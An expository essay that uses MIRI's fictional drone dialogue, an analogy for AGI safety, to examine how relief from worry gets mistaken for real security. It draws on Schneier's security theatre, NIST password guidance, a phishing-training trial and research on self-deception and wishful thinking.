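# Mistaking the feeling that a risk is handled for a system that is secure

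## The merchant-drone dialogue and the error it describes

People with good reason to fear a dangerous system sometimes stop fearing it although nobody has made it safer. A powerful person may have agreed with them, the company may have appointed an adviser, or the project may have passed a review. Their worry that nobody has dealt with the danger goes away, and they take this as a sign that the system is secure. Psychologists, economists and accident researchers have each studied parts of this error, usually under other names. It can be dangerous wherever a failure would do great harm and few of the people involved can inspect the system themselves.

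Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. In November 2017, he described the error at the end of MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue. It continues MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, which he had posted a day earlier. Both dialogues are between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, who has money and good intentions and asks the questions an intelligent outsider would ask. Amber is a philanthropist in the first dialogue and an investor in the second, where the conversation turns to a company that builds drones.

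The drones stand in for artificial intelligence. In the first dialogue, Yudkowsky steps out of character to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, and the problem of aligning it, which is roughly getting it to do what its makers want without hurting anyone. Near the end, he adds that he is trying to write for AGI the kind of safety argument that Coral recommends for passwords. A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* on the forum LessWrong remarked that everything in it applies directly if the drone company is replaced with an AGI research lab. The story also works as a story about drones, and people can make the same error when no AI is involved.

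### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Coral's judgement of the drone company depends on the first dialogue's distinction between ordinary paranoia and security mindset. Ordinary paranoia means imagining how someone might attack a system and blocking each of those attacks. Security mindset, as Yudkowsky uses the term, adds a distrust of one's own reasoning, so someone who has it looks for the assumptions the system's safety depends on and redesigns the system to need fewer of them.

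Coral's example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid expects a thief to go for the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk, or encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Someone with security mindset dislikes having to assume that nobody can read the file. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check but cannot turn back into the original, so a thief who reads the file cannot log in with what it contains. Yudkowsky took the term from Bruce Schneier, who in *The Security Mindset* (2008) contrasted good engineering, or thinking about how to make things work, with thinking about how to make them fail. In *Security Mindset*, the LessWrong contributor abramdemski explains Yudkowsky's addition in terms of argument. Because someone could go on finding and patching flaws forever, a secure system needs a positive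 argument for its security, one that rests on a few very certain assumptions and guarantees something worth having.

Some people lack even ordinary paranoia. Coral calls them happy innocents. They picture their system working, and when asked to picture it failing, they either cannot or offer something useless, such as the worry that their code will be too strong to break.

A team can go on believing for a long time that an insecure system is secure, because nothing in its daily experience contradicts that belief until someone attacks. A system that takes in one kilobyte per session has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, none of the bad ones will turn up before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the system may find one on purpose. A team can therefore fix every fault that ordinary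 testing reveals and still ship a system that the first capable thief will empty.

### Amber, Coral and Mr. Topaz

Amber's company has raised a hundred million dollars for merchant drones that will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods and learning what prices to pay. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to start thinking about security once a prototype works and a small pilot market is running. When Amber asked him whether somebody might fool the drones into giving out money, he answered that of course the company would not program them to give money to just anyone. That answer nearly settles the matter for Coral, because Topaz is imagining the drones working as he intends. Coral uses an argument about odds to conclude that the project has almost no chance of being secure, and tells Amber that the countries she wants to help will need drones from somebody else.

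Amber acknowledges that thieves could rob the customers and that a major failure could spoil the market for years, but she wants a remedy that Topaz would accept. She suggests that the other investors might get him to appoint a Special Advisor on Robustness, reporting to the chief technology officer. Coral answers that an outsider would have to win an argument every time she wanted a convenient service switched off, and would have limited political capital. On a project this novel, the person with security mindset would have to be something like a cofounder, with the personal trust of the others. Amber is also encouraged by signs that Topaz can worry. He fears that a competitor will reach the market first, and he has told the investors that he is very concerned about the ethics of drone safety and has had long conversations about it over lunch. Neither concern has any bearing on whether a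 stranger can cheat a drone. Amber then asks whether the company could add security in a couple of weeks if everyone hurried. Coral's optimistic minimum is two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less.

As the options run out, Amber suggests assuming that everything Coral says is false, since Amber can win only if it is. Coral replies that this is tempting under emotional pressure but a bad way to plan, and describes it as slipping sideways into a "private hallucinatory universe".

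Amber asks Coral to speak to Topaz politely, without dwelling on his mistakes, and to tell him that the problems are not too serious. She asks Coral not to open with attacks that sound far-fetched, such as an input long enough to overflow the memory set aside for it and give the attacker control of the machine. She also wants Coral to start with measures that take little effort, because rewriting the system in another programming language or having a board review every code change would slow Topaz down, and he would react badly. When Coral doubts that a conversation can teach Topaz a rare mental skill, Amber replies that they only need to phrase the advice cleverly enough that he will want to hear it.

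In a last long speech, Coral follows that suggestion to its conclusion, though the dialogue ends before anyone meets Topaz. Amber could change the message into something he does not mind hearing. It would sound relevant to drone security and cost him little, but it would leave the drones insecure, because securing them is unpleasant and expensive. Softening the message this way would be worse than tactless honesty. The parts Topaz dislikes are the expensive ones, which on Coral's account are the ones that secure the drones, so an adviser who removes whatever he objects to will remove those.

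Topaz then sounds agreeable, and Amber can persuade herself that she has won him as an ally. But by now he has agreed to something different from what she was worried about.

Coral then turns from Topaz to Amber. She supposes that Amber has an instinctive wish to have the high-status person (Coral says "monkey") on her side. Amber has felt this wish all along, together with her wish for secure drones, and an agreeable Topaz satisfies it completely. Because that problem really is solved, Amber feels that she has solved something, and she can let this feeling replace the unpleasant sense that the drones are still unsecured. She does not even need to believe that anyone has fixed them yet, because she can tell herself that "the bigger monkey will take care of everything" and be happy until the drones go on sale.

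Yudkowsky invented Amber, and he also decided that Topaz would be hopeless and that a softened message would achieve nothing, so the dialogue is not evidence that people commonly behave like her. Ten years earlier, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he had warned against treating stories as cases from history. A storyteller has to pick one outcome, where a forecaster could spread probability over many, and the details that fill out the story make that outcome feel like something that once happened. He admits in the same essay that he once defended a point about brain-computer interfaces by protesting that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had lost most of his hardware. The drone dialogue illustrates an error and makes it easy to imagine how one step could lead to the next, but finding out whether real people take those steps, and how often, would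 take experiments and the records of real organisations.

### A definition

To look for the error outside fiction one has to separate several things that Coral runs together. A person makes it about a system when all of these conditions hold:

1. There is a danger, a way the system could actually cause harm, whatever anyone feels about it.
2. The person feels unease, and the unease tracks the danger: it comes from some grasp of how the harm could happen.
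3. A substitute comes along. This is an event, such as an agreement, an appointment or a plan, that relieves the unease without reducing the danger.
4. The relief stops further effort. The person gives up checking, arguing or looking for alternatives, and would have gone on had the unease lasted.
5. The danger stays as it was, because nobody else removes it in the meantime.
6. The relief helps to cause the belief that somebody has dealt with the danger, or will. On the same evidence, without the comfort, the person would not have believed it.

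Requiring that the unease track the danger excludes many cases of harmless reassurance. In the dialogue, the press speculates about drones that join up into giant robots with laser eyes. An investor who worried about that and felt better after talking to Topaz would have lost nothing. Amber's case is different because she worries about theft, which Coral does expect.

Someone's own work can also make them feel that a risk is handled, even when no powerful person is involved. In the first dialogue, Coral describes programmers who decide that bad passwords are the real threat, write ever cleverer checks for them, and come away impressed with their own concern for security. Coral says people like to solve a problem with one big effort and be done, which is why some buy bottled water before a hurricane but never put up the shutters.

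False comfort becomes a practical mistake when it leads someone to stop checking. If Amber felt better after Topaz's friendly words but had the drones tested anyway, the feeling would do little harm. Yudkowsky called the harmful version motivated stopping in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007). Anyone looking for an answer must eventually decide to stop, and a hidden motive can bias that decision as easily as it biases the weighing of evidence. He suggests suspecting motivated stopping when someone has reached a comfortable conclusion without gathering evidence that was quick and easy to get. He also mentions people who avoid finding out how well a plan worked because they would lose the warm glow of having acted. Amber could easily get evidence by asking Topaz for a written security plan with dates in it, or, as a LessWrong reader proposed, by offering money to anyone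 who can break a sandboxed copy of the system.

The condition about the cause of the belief reverses the usual order, in which relief follows from believing that a problem is solved. In Amber's case, relief can come first and contribute to the belief because it has a separate source, the gain of an ally. Where relief has no separate source, the prospect of it can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Allison, who believes against the evidence that her daughter has no learning difficulties. The belief quells her fear, and on one family of theories this function explains why she misreads the evidence. Allison's belief is a motivated belief, which means she holds it partly because it is pleasant to hold, beyond what the evidence supports.

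The philosopher Alfred Mele gives similar conditions for self-deception. A motive biases how a person treats the relevant data, and this biased treatment causes her to acquire a false belief. The data she has favour the opposite belief, and she is aware at the time of a significant chance that the opposite is true. Unease is that awareness in the form of a feeling. The conditions include nothing about effort. Mele offers them as sufficient for self-deception in general, so a man who wrongly thinks he is a fine singer may meet them even though nobody is in danger.

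The definition of the drone error does not require that Amber intend to fool herself. Philosophers disagree about whether self-deception requires such an intention. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that motives can bias belief without it, and draws on an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda had 75 female and 86 male students read an article alleging that caffeine endangers women by causing a breast disease. Among the women, heavy caffeine consumers found the link less convincing than light consumers did. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the difference was much smaller and ran slightly the other way. In a version with milder hazards, the gap between the two groups of women disappeared. Everyone in the main experiment had read the same text, so the threat is the most likely explanation, and Mele sees no need to suppose that the women set out to mislead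 themselves. They may have read more critically, or less carefully. The result supports the general idea that comfort can shape belief, but it does not show that relief about one problem quiets worry about another, as Coral's speech describes.

### Cases that fall outside it

Suppose Amber hires a competent firm to attack the drones for a month. The firm misses a flaw and reports that it found none, so she stops worrying and ends her efforts to secure them. The drones are still open to theft, but she has made an honest mistake, because she would have believed a report of flaws just as readily. Poor reasoning alone would not turn it into the error the dialogue describes either. Mele describes "cold" biases, which work without any motive. For example, people give vivid information too much weight and notice confirming instances more readily than disconfirming ones. An engineer with no stake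 in the company who watches a drone refuse a forged banknote may conclude far too much from it, even though comfort plays no part. The distinction can blur because a motive can trigger the same biases. The refused banknote may stick in Amber's mind because she so badly wants it to mean something.

Suppose Topaz shows her forged test results. If she examines them as closely as she would have examined bad news and is still fooled, he has deceived her, but she has not made the error. He might instead count on her relief and give her a thin report. If she accepts it because it lets her sleep, she has helped him deceive her.

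In another version, Amber concludes that nothing can be done about Topaz, sells her stake and thinks about something else. From the outside this looks the same, because her efforts stop and the danger remains. But she still believes, correctly, that the drones are insecure. Coral recommends something close to this in saying that people must sometimes give up on what they cannot salvage. Despair can also be comforting, if Amber decides too quickly that effort is useless because that excuses her from trying. Even then, she is mistaken about her own power to help, not about whether the drones are safe.

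The hardest case is one in which Topaz, the powerful ally, keeps his word. He listens, brings in a cofounder with security mindset, delays the launch by two years and rebuilds the software, and the drones become hard to cheat. Amber is relieved and stops pressing him. She has good reason to stop if she waited to see the work. But if she stopped on the day he agreed, before he had done anything, her belief was motivated and happened to come true. The definition does not count this as the error, because the danger went away. Yet on that day she may have felt and thought exactly as the Amber in Coral's speech would have, so she could not have told which of the two she was by examining her feelings. She would have had to find out what Topaz was changing, and later have somebody try to cheat a drone.

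## Feeling secure and being secure

Amber could not have learned from her own feelings whether Topaz was making the drones any safer. Schneier (2008) gives a general reason in *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)*: people use the word "security" for two different things. One is how likely various harms are and how much countermeasures reduce them. Given enough statistics, somebody can calculate this, as insurance companies do for burglary. The other is a feeling, a reaction to the risks and countermeasures, and two neighbours in the same situation may feel differently.

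Feeling secure and being secure can each occur without the other, so there are four combinations. A householder in a quiet street who locks his doors and sleeps well feels secure and is secure. A rabbit that spots a fox feels threatened and is threatened. Schneier is more interested in the cases where the feeling doesn't match the risk. A man who is terrified of flying is much safer in the air than he feels. If he drives instead, he will probably feel safe, although when Schneier wrote the essay, cars killed about 40,000 people a year in the United States alone and aeroplanes killed only hundreds worldwide.

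Near the end of the dialogue, Coral imagines Amber feeling calm, and that calm is as mistaken as the driver's. But the driver may never have worried about cars, whereas Amber worried about the drones until Topaz sounded agreeable. Someone who looked only at how calm she was afterwards would miss that change.

Experience often corrects a false feeling of security. Schneier argued in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (2008) that people bring their feelings into line with the facts when they have seen enough successes and failures to draw a conclusion and are not too emotional to draw it. If somebody sells a useless burglar alarm, buyers will soon learn from the crime figures that it doesn't work. If he sells a national system against terrorism, and there were no attacks before it and none after, nobody can tell whether it works. Until the drones go on sale, Amber can't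 tell whether her security works either, because she has no customers for thieves to rob.

### Security theatre

Protecting people can make them feel more secure if they notice the protection. Measures that do nothing to improve their security can also make them feel more secure, as long as they don't notice that the measures don't work. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) calls such measures security theatre. His examples include the guards who check photo identification in office lobbies, although nobody has explained how knowing that a visitor has a card with his picture on it protects the building. He also cites the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the attacks of September 2001 with no bullets in their guns.

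Security theatre arises because a frightened public wants something done and politicians want to show that they are doing it. Schneier thinks the most effective work against terrorism includes intelligence, ordinary police investigation and emergency response, but this work happens mostly out of sight and wins few votes. In London, the police caught a group who planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Because the police followed evidence, they would have caught the group whatever its target or weapon. Passengers saw none of this investigation, only airport staff taking away their bottles.

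Security theatre needs a performer and an audience, and the performer often knows that the show does not make anyone safer. The error in the drone story can happen without a performer or an audience. Amber softens her own advice, Topaz agrees to it and may mean every word, and she could feel the same relief sitting alone at home. Theatre also does not always lead to the error. A passenger who notices that the guns are empty and keeps worrying has not made it, nor has a passenger who was never worried, because he had no unease to lose. The two overlap when a show calms somebody who had good reason to worry and would otherwise have acted.

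Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, defended some security theatre, which he defined as security designed mainly to make people feel more secure. While visiting friends in hospital who had just had a baby, he noticed that every newborn wore an ankle bracelet with a radio tag that would set off an alarm if anyone carried the child out of the ward. Strangers had abducted about 233 infants in the United States in 22 years, or about 1 in 375,000 of those born, while 1 in 145 babies died in infancy. Abductions had also become much rarer, mostly because hospitals had taught people how to prevent them. He concluded that the bracelets were mainly there to reassure mothers, who had to watch doctors take their babies away for repeated tests. The mothers' fear was greater than the risk, and a cheap bracelet brought it closer to the actual risk.

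Schneier also defends the tamper-resistant packaging that drug companies introduced in the 1980s after some widely reported poisonings. A poisoner can push a syringe through the seal, but the risk was already minimal, and the packaging left people about as calm as they should have been. Still, he thinks security theatre is usually not worth the money, time and sometimes freedom it takes. Too much of it makes people feel safer than they are, and politicians and companies can use it to avoid the hard work of protecting anyone. In *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)*, Schneier (2008) recommends at most a little of it, alongside real security. In 2007 he thought the troops with empty guns were probably the right thing for a nervous public, but two years later he wanted leaders to reassure people by behaving as if they were not afraid.

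Sandman (2018), in *False Sense of Security*, doubts that needless precautions usually calm people. Sandman, who spent his career advising organisations on how to talk about risk, thinks that when the authorities act, many people infer that the danger must be real. In the late 1990s, American health officials removed thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, from most vaccines. They acted largely to reassure parents, despite strong evidence that it was safe, but he expects that many parents took the removal as proof of harm. Neither he nor Schneier reports how people felt before and after these measures, so their disagreement rests on judgement about a handful of cases.

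Even if Schneier is right about the bracelets, his defence would not cover a comforting gesture from Topaz, because it applies where somebody knows that the risk is small. Hospitals could count abductions, but nobody has such a count for a new kind of drone, and the only security professional Amber has asked thinks the danger is enormous.

### Why "Password1!" passes

People who adopt security measures that only look effective sometimes believe in them. In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral gives the example of a website that requires every password to mix capitals, lowercase letters, digits and punctuation. Customers and investors are impressed, because they assume that anyone who imposes such an odd and inconvenient rule must care a lot about security. The people who run the website assume the same about themselves. Coral concludes that nobody there knew what they were doing, because the rule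 rejects "correct horse battery staple", a phrase from the webcomic XKCD, and accepts "Password1!".

The rule only checks which kinds of character a password contains, and "Password1!" has all of them. If people picked ten characters at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard, there would be about 6 × 10^19 possible passwords, and a thief who tested ten billion a second would need about 190 years to try them all. But people do not pick at random. When a website requires a capital, a digit and a symbol, someone who would have chosen "password" capitalizes the first letter and adds a 1 and an exclamation mark at the end. Thieves know this, so they start with words, stolen passwords and the usual alterations, and reach "Password1!" almost at once.

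Four words picked at random from a list of 2,000 give about 1.6 × 10^13 combinations. That is plenty if the website limits how often anyone can guess. A thief who steals the file of scrambled passwords faces no such limit, and at ten billion guesses a second could try them all in under half an hour. So even someone with a good phrase depends on the website to use a scrambling method that is slow to compute.

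One LessWrong reader thought Coral was unfair. The reader argued that the password rule is there for people who would otherwise protect a bank account with "password", and that it may stop a relative from getting in by typing the dog's name. The rule is also easy to program, whereas measuring a password's real strength is hard because the website receives no information about how somebody came up with it. The reader also complained that Coral sneers at companies that take a small step but doesn't criticize the many that take none.

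The current standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), supports Coral on the rule itself. Its volume on logging in, SP 800-63B-4, bans rules that require mixtures of character types. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only protection on an account, or at least eight if the user must also prove their identity another way, such as with a code from a phone. The service must check each new password against a list of common, expected and stolen ones, and it must limit failed attempts. In an appendix, NIST gives "Password1!" as an example of how predictably people respond to the old rules.

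The reader's objection is partly right. According to NIST, studies of stolen passwords showed that mixed characters help less than people first thought, which is weaker than saying they don't help at all. This finding also suggests that some of the websites Coral laughs at were following what was then considered good advice. The point about difficulty is less convincing, because a programmer can check a password against a list without a theory of password strength, and a decent list will block both "password" and "Password1!".

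Coral also makes fun of such lists. She imagines a project leader who tells investors that his system will reject over nine thousand common passwords and shows thirty-six of them on a slide, where one investor is delighted to see his own. Rejecting common passwords is sensible by today's standard, but the investors conclude too much from it. If one of them had been worried that thieves would cheat the drones, and the slide reassured him, he would be making Amber's mistake, because the list protects against password guessing, which wasn't his worry.

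### A trial of phishing training

An organisation can test how well a familiar safeguard works if it is willing to leave some people without it. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report such a trial in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, carried out at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run these exercises monthly, and selling this training is a multi-billion-dollar industry.

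In the trial, 19,789 employees each received one fake email a month in eight months of 2023. The hospital randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson. It was either a page to read or an exercise with questions, and it covered either phishing in general or the email that had fooled them.

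On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The control group's click rate averaged just under 14% across the trial's ten emails, so training prevented about one click in eight. Click rates depended far more on the email than on training. Fewer than 2% of the people who received a message about their Outlook password clicked on it, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy, and the trained groups did hardly better on that email than the control group. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

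Preventing one click in eight helps, but a thief may need only one click. Suppose a hundred people receive an email and decide independently whether to click. If each has a 14% chance of clicking, the chance that nobody clicks is less than one in a million. If training lowers each person's chance to 12%, the chance that nobody clicks rises to about three in a million.

The hospital also required a yearly security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. This is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned the course dates at random and the comparison would have missed a benefit that stayed constant all year. The researchers can partly explain the small effect of the monthly lessons. Most employees did not click in any given month and so saw no lesson, and more than half of those who saw one left the page within ten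 seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though they may have been more careful already.

In the trial, a respected and expensive measure gave little protection. The trial recorded only clicks, so we can't tell from it whether employees or their managers relaxed because of the measure.

### Does reassurance make people careless?

Many people think that feeling better protected leads people to take more risks, an idea that psychologists and safety researchers call risk compensation. If the phishing lessons had strongly encouraged risk-taking in this way, the trained groups should have clicked more often than the control group, but on average they clicked less. However, Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lain and colleagues, who followed 14,000 employees of a large organisation for 15 months and found that trained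 employees failed more often than untrained ones. False confidence could explain that result, but the higher failure rate alone is not enough to establish the cause.

Sandman warns that people complain about a "false sense of security" mostly when they already dislike a precaution. In 2014, California repealed a law that made food workers wear gloves, on the grounds that gloves could make them careless. Flu experts who see little use in masks often say that masks give false security, but they hardly ever say it about the flu vaccine, which is usually less than 50% effective. The warnings about masks stop when hospitals make unvaccinated staff wear them.

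He still thinks the problem can be real. Any precaution people know about makes them feel safer, and if it works at all it also makes them safer, but the feeling can grow more than the safety. People then lose interest in other precautions they still need. This does the most harm when the hazard is serious and every available precaution is weak, so that people should take several. Officials who oversell one precaution, because they fear nobody will bother with it otherwise, discourage people from taking the others.

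Overselling may not even be necessary. Jody Lanard, Sandman's wife and colleague, was training officials in Southeast Asia who wanted to recommend hand washing against bird flu, although it helps only a little. She and the officials tested two messages on small groups of hotel staff in Malaysia. Staff who heard that hand washing was not all that great, but the best protection available, planned to wash their hands more than those who heard it praised. Sandman admits that a few hotel workers' guesses about their own future behaviour prove very little.

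His best evidence for carelessness comes from a 2017 study in the *American Journal of Infection Control*. Among healthcare workers who had a flu-like illness that season, 45% of the vaccinated went to work while ill, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. The vaccinated may have assumed they only had a cold. But vaccination wasn't randomly assigned, and staff who give in to pressure to be vaccinated may also give in to pressure to come to work.

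Other findings suggest the opposite effect. People who get a flu shot every year take more of the other recommended precautions than people who do not. Sandman attributes this partly to worry, which leads people to do both, and partly to a wish to be consistent, because people who have taken one precaution come to see themselves as taking the risk seriously. In 2013 he thought this effect was strong enough to make false security from flu shots unlikely. By 2018 he believed that both effects were real and that either could be stronger.

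People therefore don't necessarily grow careless when something reassures them. But Amber differs from someone who has had a flu shot in two ways that could matter. The shot gives some protection, so a person who relaxes slightly afterwards may be judging the risk correctly, while a friendly word from Topaz protects nobody. Some other precautions against flu, such as washing one's hands, also take only a few seconds, whereas if Amber keeps pressing Topaz she may lose his goodwill, and perhaps the project. This gives her a much stronger motive to accept any sign that she can stop.

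## Comforting beliefs in one person and in a group

Having a motive to believe something doesn't prove that the motive had any effect. Suppose Topaz sends Amber a file on the drones' security, and a month later Amber believes the drones are secure when they are not. She may have misread a table, which would be an unmotivated error. She may have understood the file but rated theft less likely than the evidence warranted because she wanted it to be unlikely, which would be wishful thinking. Or she may have put the file in a drawer unread because she suspected it contained bad news, which economists call information avoidance.

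Philosophers disagree about how self-deception differs from wishful thinking. Some think that a self-deceiver intends to mislead himself and a wishful thinker doesn't. Others deny that self-deception requires this intention and distinguish the two by the evidence. On one view, the self-deceiver recognises the evidence against his belief, while Mele suggests that he may merely have stronger evidence against it than a wishful thinker has. An investor who has never met Coral and hopes the drones will be fine is a wishful thinker. Amber has heard Coral explain at length why they will fail, so if she came to believe them secure, self-deception would be the better word, even if the same thing went on in her head as in the investor's.

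A wish can affect how someone interprets the evidence he already has. Mele imagines Sid, who is fond of his classmate Roz. When she refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get. A wish can also affect which evidence someone acquires, and information avoidance is the extreme case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, a student who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results. When she sees an email from her teacher about her performance, she feels a flash of dread and ignores the email. If she freely admitted that she would rather not know, the philosopher Richard Holton would call her wilfully ignorant but not self-deceived, because she would not be mistaken about herself.

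People don't believe everything they would like to believe, so a theory of motivated belief has to explain why a wish biases some beliefs and not others. Mele's answer is that it depends on how much the person would lose by being wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of Josh, who loves a particular chocolate and would hate to learn that its maker exploits farmers. If he wrongly thinks the chocolate is untainted, he loses little that he cares about, so he asks for little evidence. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he could lose his credibility through the same mistake, so he would look harder. The theory also explains unwelcome beliefs, such as when a jealous husband who dreads looking a fool decides on scant evidence that his wife is unfaithful. If Mele is right, people should become more realistic when their mistakes would do them more harm, and experiments can test this.

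### What would show a motive at work

A false belief can be comforting without being held for that reason. Mele cites a survey of a million high school seniors in which 70% rated themselves above average as leaders and only 2% below. Vanity would explain this, but perhaps students also defined leadership by the things they did well. Evidence from daily life has a similar weakness. People at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder, tend to be optimistic about their health and reluctant to be tested. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody varied these people's reasons for optimism, so their optimism may not come from fear.

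To show that a belief is motivated, an experimenter has to change what people want to be true, keep their evidence the same and see whether the belief changes. Kunda's caffeine experiment came close, since all the students read the same article. But the women had chosen how much coffee to drink, so the heavy drinkers may have differed from the light ones in other ways.

The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky controlled the motive more directly, in a study that Mele discusses. They had people hold a forearm in cold water until they could no longer bear it. Then they told one group that a high tolerance indicated a healthy heart, and another group that a low tolerance did. On a second attempt, people tended to shift their tolerance in whichever direction meant good news, and most of them denied having tried to. But the researchers didn't pay people to judge their hearts correctly,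 and had no measure of their actual heart health to compare with their beliefs.

### Five experiments with shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues gave people a task with correct answers and paid them for getting those answers right. In the first of five experiments, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory, each with an electrode on one wrist, watched a striped patch appear on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether the stripes leaned left or right. Before each trial, they learned which direction could lead to a shock. If the stripes leaned that way, a shock followed one time in three, within eight seconds of the answer. Each person had chosen the shock's strength beforehand, at a level they rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain.

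People's answers had no effect on the shock, and correct answers could earn money, so they had good reason to report what they saw. The researchers kept switching which direction signalled a shock, so that a general tendency to see stripes lean left would cancel out. They measured wishful thinking as how much more accurate people were on harmless patterns than on threatening ones. The other experiments were online and used money instead of shocks.

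| Experiment | People | What they judged | What they feared | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | The tilt of one striped patch | An electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | The tilt of one striped patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | The general tilt of eight patches in a row | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were blue or red | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
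| 5 | 600 | The tilt of one striped patch | Losing £0.50, or missing a gain of £0.50 | About 14 for losses, about −5 for gains |

Over the first four experiments, people identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the threat reduced their accuracy above chance by almost a third. In all four experiments, the gap was larger when the patterns were harder to identify. In the first, it was about 2.5 percentage points for the easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest.

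The gap does not seem to come from people answering "harmless" to be safe, in the belief that their answers controlled the shocks and losses. When asked at the end of the second, third and fourth experiments, 81% of the participants correctly said that their answers had made no difference. Their gap was 8.3 points, against 9.7 for the other participants, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The threat mostly tilted people's answers towards "harmless" rather than making them worse at the task in general. If fear had made them worse, they should have done clearly better when nothing threatened them. In the two main experiments that included a condition without a threat, accuracy in that condition lay between the two accuracies under threat, and in the dot task it was almost exactly their average.

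The tilt was usually slight. In the first experiment, where people also stated how sure they were, they put the chance that they had seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6% on average, when it was really 50%. The tilt also varied between people. Those with a large gap in one half of the trials tended to have a large one in the other half, and some people consistently erred towards the threat. The researchers can't fully explain why the gap was four times as large in one experiment as in another, but they suggest that an advertisement mentioning electric shocks may have attracted people who don't much mind them.

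### Fear of losing and hope of winning

Earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking had mostly found little of it or contradicted one another. Guy Mayraz reported in 2011 that people's price forecasts followed their stakes in the price, but when other researchers tried to replicate this, their participants were too pessimistic. Alexander Coutts found wishful thinking in one of three tasks, and Kai Barron found no sign that people gave more weight to good news about a prize than to bad news. In 2007, two psychologists who pooled earlier studies concluded that people's wishes affected which outcome they predicted, but not their confidence or the probability they gave.

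Nearly all the experiments in economics had offered people a chance to win money, so Engelmann and colleagues ran a fifth experiment to test whether this mattered. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one kind of pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p whenever one kind appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. The group that could lose money showed the usual wishful thinking, with an accuracy gap of about 14 points. The group that could gain money showed the opposite tendency and was about 5 points more accurate on patterns that brought no gain.

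That small reversal may reflect hedging rather than pessimism. A person who answers "no gain" may at least earn the bonus for a correct answer if no gain comes. The reversal almost disappeared among people who said they liked risk, as the hedging explanation would predict. Either way, wishful thinking appeared only when people had something to lose, and those people also reported more anxiety and less excitement. This is a plausible reason for the earlier failures, although it rests on a single comparison. It also matches Coral's account of Amber, who is trying to get rid of a fear.

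### A formula for wishful thinking, and where it failed

Before looking at the data, Engelmann and colleagues wrote down how much wishful thinking to expect from someone who weighs its comforts against its costs:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

W is wishful thinking, measured as the gap between a person's confidence in the right answer when it is harmless and when it is threatening. Z is how bad the shock would be, and q is the chance that a threatening pattern brings one, which was one third in the first four experiments. σ is how much the person suffers in advance from thinking about a future harm. Economists call such feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, anticipatory utility. The product σqZ is the dread a person feels when certain of having seen a dangerous pattern. In the denominator, M is the prize for accuracy and λ is the mental strain of believing something other than what one saw. The researchers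 assume that this strain is greater when the pattern is clearer.

The formula can be derived by considering someone who is honestly 70% sure of having seen a dangerous pattern. If he talks himself down by x, his dread falls in proportion to x, while his losses grow with x². On average he loses Mx²/2 of the prize, and he also spends λx² in mental effort. He therefore loses very little by the first small shift, and he continues until any further relief would be outweighed by the further loss, which happens when x = σqZ / (M + 2λ). Had the other direction been dangerous, he would have talked himself up by the same amount, so the two cases differ by 2x, which is why the formula begins with a 2.

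As an invented example, if σqZ is 0.2, M is 1 and λ is 1.5, then x is 0.05 and W is 0.10. With that x, he ends up 65% sure of a dangerous pattern or 75% sure of a harmless one. If the prize rises to 20, W falls below 0.02. If the shock becomes twice as bad, W doubles.

As the formula predicted, W was greater than zero whenever people faced a threat, and it was larger when the pattern was unclear. The formula's predictions about M and Z did not fit the data. In the first three experiments, the larger prize was 20, 80 and 200 times the smaller one, and none of these increases significantly reduced wishful thinking. People had noticed the money, since they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder. In the second experiment, wishful thinking on threatening patterns cost them about 87p of an £8 bonus on average. These results count against the idea, shared by Mele's theory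 and the formula, that people distort less when errors have worse consequences. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious, but it increased the gap by only 2.7 points, which may have been chance.

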